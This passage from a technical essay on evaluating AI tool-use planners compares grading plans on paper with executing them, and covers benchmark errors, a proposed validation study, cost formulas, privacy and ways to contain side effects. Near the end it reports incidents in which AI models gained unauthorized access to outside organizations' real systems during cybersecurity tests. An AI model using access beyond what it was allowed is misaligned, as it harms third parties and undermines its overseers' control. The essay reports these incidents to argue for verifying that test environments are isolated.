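| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5% | 84.5% | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% | 88.0% | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% | 92.0% | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0% | 65.5% | 54 | 56 | 63 |
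| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% | 62.5% | 47 | 58 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% | 83.5% | 57 | 62 | 69 |

Revision raised the executed score in all six cases, by 3 to 7 points, which shows that criticizing a written plan before any tool runs can improve performance.

It is weaker evidence that APB's scores predict execution. Gemini 3 Pro's comments may have improved the plans even if the scores are a poor guide to how well plans execute, and Sun and colleagues didn't execute plans that the models had revised without its help. Gemini 3 Pro was also told not to leak information, which suggests that it had access to reference material, and some of its comments may have contained hints anyway.

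The sizes of the gains don't match well either. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-235B both improved by about 30 points when scored without execution, but with execution GPT-4o gained 7 points and Qwen3-VL-235B only 3. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4o had the largest gain without execution and Qwen3-VL-235B had the largest with it.

The table contains a little direct evidence of per-model agreement between paper and executed scores. Comparing the three models in pairs, for both benchmarks and both versions of the plans, gives 12 comparisons. In 10 of them, the same model has the higher paper score and the higher executed score. In the other two, the executed scores differ by only 0.1 and 2 points. But these comparisons reuse the same three models, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be. A direct test would require reporting, for each of the 400 tasks, whether the judge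 approved the plan and whether the run succeeded.

### Errors in executed tests

All these comparisons treat the executed result as the truth, but it is sometimes wrong. A correct plan fails if a service is down, as many of the services in ToolBench were. A failed call can also look like a success. *MCPToolBench++* describes servers that return the standard success code, 200, with a message such as "Geocoding failed" inside the response.

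The grading software also makes mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another Terminal-Bench task, the same reference solution passed on some runs and failed on others.

The recorded answers can also be wrong. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), which measured whether models knew when to ask for missing information, excluded 31 items from BFCL's multi-turn tasks because their reference answers were faulty. In two of the underlying scenarios, the year on a credit card was off by one. Keeping the faulty items would have changed no model's score by more than 0.8 points, so faulty verdicts on single items had little effect on the averages, as in the invented example.

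Even a genuine pass may be weak evidence of tool use, since *EmailBench* notes that an agent can pass a scenario without calling any tool. Some failures on *EmailBench* may also come from the environment, because folder counters don't change after the agent moves a message.

Because a test with execution can make such errors, its disagreement with a test without execution doesn't show which one is wrong. If the executed test gave the wrong verdict on 5% of plans, even a perfect test without execution would agree with it on only 95% of them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses experts' judgments of complete runs as the standard and looks for runs where a benchmark's verdict differs from theirs.

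### A study that would settle the question

Kumar and colleagues reported exact matches for one set of requests and win rates for another, so they never published both results for the same plans. Guo and colleagues ran the same planners on real and simulated APIs, but they tested only three models and compared success rates rather than individual plans.

A better study would have about 20 planners write complete plans for the same 500 tasks. The tasks should include some that change data and some with several correct solutions. The researchers would then freeze the plans and do the following:

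1. Grade every plan with each method that needs no real functions: comparison with a reference, a run against pseudo-functions, a type check and a language-model judge.
2. Run the same plans on a working replica that they had checked against the real service, and compare the final database with the correct state. Each plan should run on several databases, so that a wrong plan like Plan C can't pass by luck.
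3. Have experts review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which test gave which verdict.
4. Publish a two-by-two table for every planner and method, along with the correlation between the planners' paper and executed scores.

This would be large enough to measure both kinds of agreement reasonably well. If 500 of a planner's plans passed the check without execution and 10% of those failed when run, the 95% confidence interval for that failure rate would be about 7% to 13%. With 20 planners, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.88 would be roughly 0.72 to 0.95, much narrower than the one for the seven models in the GLM-4 report. The researchers should also calculate the correlation for the strongest planners alone, because BFCL's paired scores disagreed among the strongest models.

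Each planner should generate its plans more than once. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) found that scores on sets of 60 BFCL tasks varied by up to 3.3 points between runs of the same model, enough to reverse the ranking of two planners with similar scores.

Finally, the planners should attempt the same tasks step by step with real API responses, which let them recover from some mistakes. Scores without execution might predict very well whether a plan fixed in advance works, but poorly whether the planner would eventually complete the task.

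## Cost, privacy and the risk of side effects

In the last step of that study, 20 planners would each attempt 500 tasks once with real responses, for a total of 10,000 runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or $1.84 per run. At that rate, the 10,000 runs would cost $18,400. Execution can also expose private data and change things outside the test, and both are harder to price.

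### A formula for the bill

Let *N* be the number of tasks, *R* the number of attempts at each, *T* the cost of the tokens in one attempt, *A* the cost of its API calls, and *B* the cost of building the test. Then

total cost = *B* + *N* × *R* × (*T* + *A*)

*T* covers every language model involved, including any simulator, simulated customer or judge.

τ-bench makes a good example. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) gives the size of its test sets as 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, so four attempts at each make 660 runs. The tools run on a replica, so *A* is zero. Kapoor and colleagues logged 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. Suppose that a τ-bench run uses the same number, and that the planner writes 5,000 of them and reads 110,000, of which 90,000 repeat text from earlier steps and qualify for the lower "cached" price. This table uses the prices that *TraceBench* (2026) listed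 in August 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Planner | New input | Cached input | Output | 660 runs | 660 runs without the cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 30 | $195 | $462 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 25 | $178 | $446 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0.20 | 12 | $78 | $185 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.30 | 0.059 | 1.20 | $11 | $26 |

Simulating the customer with GPT-5.5 adds $86 to the cost of testing any planner, assuming the simulator reads 20,000 uncached tokens and writes 1,000 in each run. That is more than the total cost of running Gemini 3.1 Pro as the planner.

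The figure of 115,000 tokens may well be too low. Kapoor and colleagues' totals imply an average price of $16 per million tokens, but Claude Opus 4.1, one of their expensive models, cost $15 per million input tokens. The logs probably leave out some tokens, unless an unusually large share were output tokens, which cost more. The average also mixes customer service with coding and web browsing.

Token use is hard to predict for any particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own token use before starting a coding task and found this very difficult even for leading models. A small pilot run helps, but *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs measured on a sample may not match those of the full benchmark.

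Long runs are expensive mainly because a step-by-step planner rereads its history at every step. That history includes every earlier tool output, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes in its token accounting for language models that control drones. In the coding sessions that SyFI's *TraceLab* measured, an average step with Claude carried over 194,361 tokens of earlier text, added 8,479 new ones and produced 690. At the Opus 4.6 prices above, such a step costs about $0.16 with the cache discount and $1.03 without it.

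Building the test can cost more than running it. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote shared software for the job. If a week's work costs $3,000, that is more than ten times the cost of testing GPT-5.5 with its simulated customer. Writing a new replica and checking it against the real service would take even longer.

### What each method costs to run

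The same formula gives a rough comparison of the five methods. Suppose each task is a single request that needs ten tool calls, and GPT-5.5 does all the work. Writing a plan in advance costs 5.5 cents, based on reading 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and writing 1,000. A real API call costs 1 cent, the price of a web search in Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*. A simulator reads 5,000 tokens for each call, close to the peak length of the training samples for EnvSimBench's simulator. The table excludes the costs of building the test, judging the answers and writing a final answer after substitution.

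| Method | Cost of one run | 660 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference plan | one plan: $0.055 | $36 |
| Pseudo-functions | a plan and two repairs: $0.165 | $109 |
| Substitution | the same, and ten real calls: $0.265 | $175 |
| Full execution on a replica | 115,000 tokens: $0.295 | $195 |
| Full execution on a paid service | the same, and ten real calls: $0.395 | $261 |
| Simulation | 115,000 tokens, and ten simulated calls: $0.545 | $360 |

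On these assumptions, simulation costs the most to run, because a simulated call costs 2.5 cents and a real one costs 1 cent. The order depends heavily on the choice of simulator. With MiniMax-M2.7, a simulated call would cost about 0.15 cents, making simulation cheaper than the paid service. EnvSimBench's samples are also long because they include the tool's source code and stored data, which a simulator working only from descriptions doesn't read.

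A small trained simulator is another way to save money. In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model cut costs by over 90%, but they measured this by replacing a group of large models in a system for building test environments, and they give no breakdown in dollars. With the small model, the system produced 204 environments that passed the quality check, up from 191, although they acknowledge that the check overlaps with the model's training data. More than half of the model's predictions of stored data were still wrong, so the saving would be of little use to an evaluator who needs an accurate database at the end of a run.

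Kumar and colleagues compared the average number of tokens each planning method used per query on PrivateEval. They show the results in a bar chart, without numbers in the text, and conclude that TOPGUN is economical. This is plausible because, as *LLM Agents for Tool Planning & Function Calling* explains, the tree-search planner DFSDT can use many tokens on attempts that fail, whereas TOPGUN writes one program and repairs it.

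A fair comparison would also include the cost of writing the pseudo-functions. CodeSynth needs at least two model calls per tool, so PrivateEval's 162 tools take at least 324 calls, or more than three for each of its 100 queries. A company that reuses the functions for thousands of requests can ignore this cost, but for a single small test, writing them may cost as much as planning.

### Published bills for executed tests

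Tests with long tasks cost more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs a median of about $800 in API fees. All 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark, cost about $46,000, an average of $190. At that average, eight runs would cost $1,520, almost twice the median, which suggests that a few expensive agents account for much of the total.

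A single benchmark can cost more than that. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a price of $2,829 before caching for one run of a leading model on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning. It also describes a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks. Much of that difference came from the scaffold, the program that manages the model's prompts and tool calls, so a budget based on the model's price alone could be far off.

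These costs multiply during development because a team retests its planner after every change. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars. Thirty passes at $400 would cost $12,000. *EarlyEval* proposes stopping a run once software can predict whether it will succeed, and reports large savings on three benchmarks with little change in success rates or rankings. The method is better suited to comparing planners than to approving a particular plan. In the online shop, Plan A and the version that omits the refund are identical until the last call, so a prediction made before that call could not distinguish them.

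Precise scores are also expensive. If a planner succeeds on half of 165 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 3.9 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks, and so about four times the running cost. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* points out that the differences between agents on a leaderboard may be too small for the benchmark to resolve. Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30% on a set of scientific tasks, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A buyer would want to know whether that three-point difference was real before paying five times as much.

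Prices also change between tests. *AstaBench* (2025) calculates every agent's cost from a frozen price list, so testing an agent after a price cut doesn't make it look cheaper. The list is useful for comparing agents but not for budgeting future use, since its prices may be out of date.

### Who sees what

A test can involve three parties: the owner of the functions, an outside evaluator, and the company that hosts the planner's model. What the evaluator and the host learn depends on the method:

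| Method | What the outside evaluator sees | What the model's host sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reference plan, pseudo-functions, or simulation from descriptions | function signatures and test requests | the same |
| Substitution by the owner | signatures, requests, results and any error messages the owner sends back | signatures, requests and any errors used for repairs |
| Simulation from recorded responses | signatures, requests and the recordings | the same, if it also hosts the simulator |
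| Execution on the live service | signatures, requests, real responses and often the keys | signatures, requests and real responses |
| Execution on a replica with invented accounts | signatures, requests and the replica's behavior | signatures, requests and invented responses |

Signatures alone can reveal how a business operates. The description of `refund` in the online shop shows that the shop refunds orders in full. An outsider who saw a function called `override_fraud_check(order_id, manager_id)` would learn that the shop scores orders for fraud and that a manager can ignore the result. The owner can rename functions and fields before sharing them, as Zan and colleagues did with Pandas, but clear names help a planner, so renaming makes the test harder than the real task. A confidentiality agreement, or a planner that runs on the owner's own computers, protects the signatures without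 making the test harder.

With substitution, customers' data and access keys can stay with the owner, but error messages sent to the evaluator for debugging can expose private information. A message might read "no valid card for maria.lopez@example.com", and database errors can include server addresses, parts of queries or even passwords. The owner can instead send back the line number and a general category, such as "missing field" or "permission denied", with all values removed. A planner that receives even these limited errors and tries again is no longer working from descriptions alone, so the evaluator should report its first-attempt score separately.

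Live execution exposes more personal data than any other method. Tool outputs go back into the prompt, so a customer's address reaches the model's host when the planner first reads it and again at every later step. A program that passes results directly from one tool to the next can keep them out of the prompt. The logs also need protection. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, which helps other researchers, but an evaluator who had run the same tests on real customers' accounts could not safely do so.

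Recorded responses and caches keep personal data after the test is over. If a customer asks the shop to delete their account, someone has to remember to delete the copy of their order history in the evaluator's cache too. Replacing the names and numbers takes care, because each real order number must map to the same false one in every recording. Otherwise `cancel_order` will reject a number that `find_orders` has just returned. The false dates must also be in the same sequence as the real ones, or Plan A could appear to cancel the wrong order.

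A replica filled with invented accounts avoids most of these problems, as long as the owner deletes any real recordings used to build it before sharing the replica with outsiders.

### Deletions, payments and messages

A shop can undo only some effects of a test. It can restore a deleted record if it has a backup. It may be able to reverse a mistaken payment, though perhaps with a fee and a delay. It can't unsend an email telling a customer their order is cancelled.

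Repetition makes this worse. An evaluator who ran 660 cancellation tasks on the live shop would cancel up to 660 real orders, and a planner that retried after a slow response might refund the same order twice. Substitution lets the owner read each plan first, which is practical for a dozen plans but tedious for hundreds. A reader could also easily miss the mistake in Plan C, because nothing in it looks dangerous.

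### Dry runs, test accounts and snapshots

Between a pseudo-function and a live call there are intermediate options that use some of the real service's code without all of its consequences.

In a **dry run**, the service checks a request as usual but doesn't carry it out. Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers, offers this for many commands. With the option `--dry-run=server`, the real server checks a deletion request and reports what it would do, but doesn't delete the object. This catches wrong names and missing permissions that a pseudo-function would miss. Dry runs work less well for plans with several steps, because earlier steps don't make the changes that later steps depend on. If the shop refunds only cancelled orders, a dry run of Plan A would accept the cancellation but reject the refund, because the order hasn't been cancelled.

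A **vendor test account** is a separate area of a real service with no real money or customers. Stripe gives developers test keys and made-up card numbers, including some that it always declines, so an evaluator can check whether a planner detects a failed payment. Changes persist, so plans with several steps work. The account starts almost empty, so the evaluator has to add enough orders to expose a mistake like Plan C's. The main danger is using a live key by accident. Stripe's secret test keys begin with `sk_test_` and its live ones with `sk_live_`, so the test program can exit at startup unless the key has the test prefix.

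A **snapshot** is a saved copy of a system's state that the evaluator restores after each run. In the database program PostgreSQL, for example, an evaluator can keep a template of the shop's data, create a fresh copy for each plan and delete the copy afterward. The planner can then cancel or delete anything without affecting the next run. Copying real customer data doesn't remove the privacy risk, so the evaluator needs to use invented records or run the tests on the data owner's computers. Restoring a snapshot reverses only changes to the copied system. If the copied shop is still connected to the real email service, customers will get any messages the planner sends.

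### Checking what a test is connected to

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic also faults the models' conduct, but it believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

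Evaluators should verify what a test environment is connected to rather than rely on its documentation or the prompt. Before the first run, they should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The network should block all outgoing traffic except to the replica and the model, and log every blocked attempt. Contractors' environments need the same check, since an outside partner built all the tests in these incidents.

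Checking for side effects afterward is much harder. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and encouraged other AI companies to review their own tests. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in those runs and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts.

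### The cost of finding errors later

Tests that run nothing are cheaper, but an error they miss can cost more once the planner is in use. Kapoor and colleagues examined logs of runs executed in a test environment and found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights, a mistake that no customer had to pay for.

Execution is worth its extra cost *E* if

*p* × *L* > *E*

where *p* is the chance that it reveals an error which would otherwise reach customers, and *L* is the loss that error would cause. Suppose that the online shop gets 1,000 cancellation requests a month, that 300 come from customers with several orders, and that each wrong cancellation costs $20 to put right. A planner that writes Plan C then costs the shop $6,000 a month. In the earlier comparison, running 660 tasks on a replica cost $158 more than comparing plans with a reference. If the replica already exists, execution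 pays for itself when *p* is above about 3%. If someone first has to spend a $3,000 week building it, *p* must be above 53%.

The threshold falls the longer the error goes unnoticed. After three months, the loss from Plan C would be $18,000, and execution would have been worthwhile, even counting the week of building, if *p* was above about 18%. The calculation counts only the shop's losses, not the inconvenience to customers still waiting for the cancelled orders.
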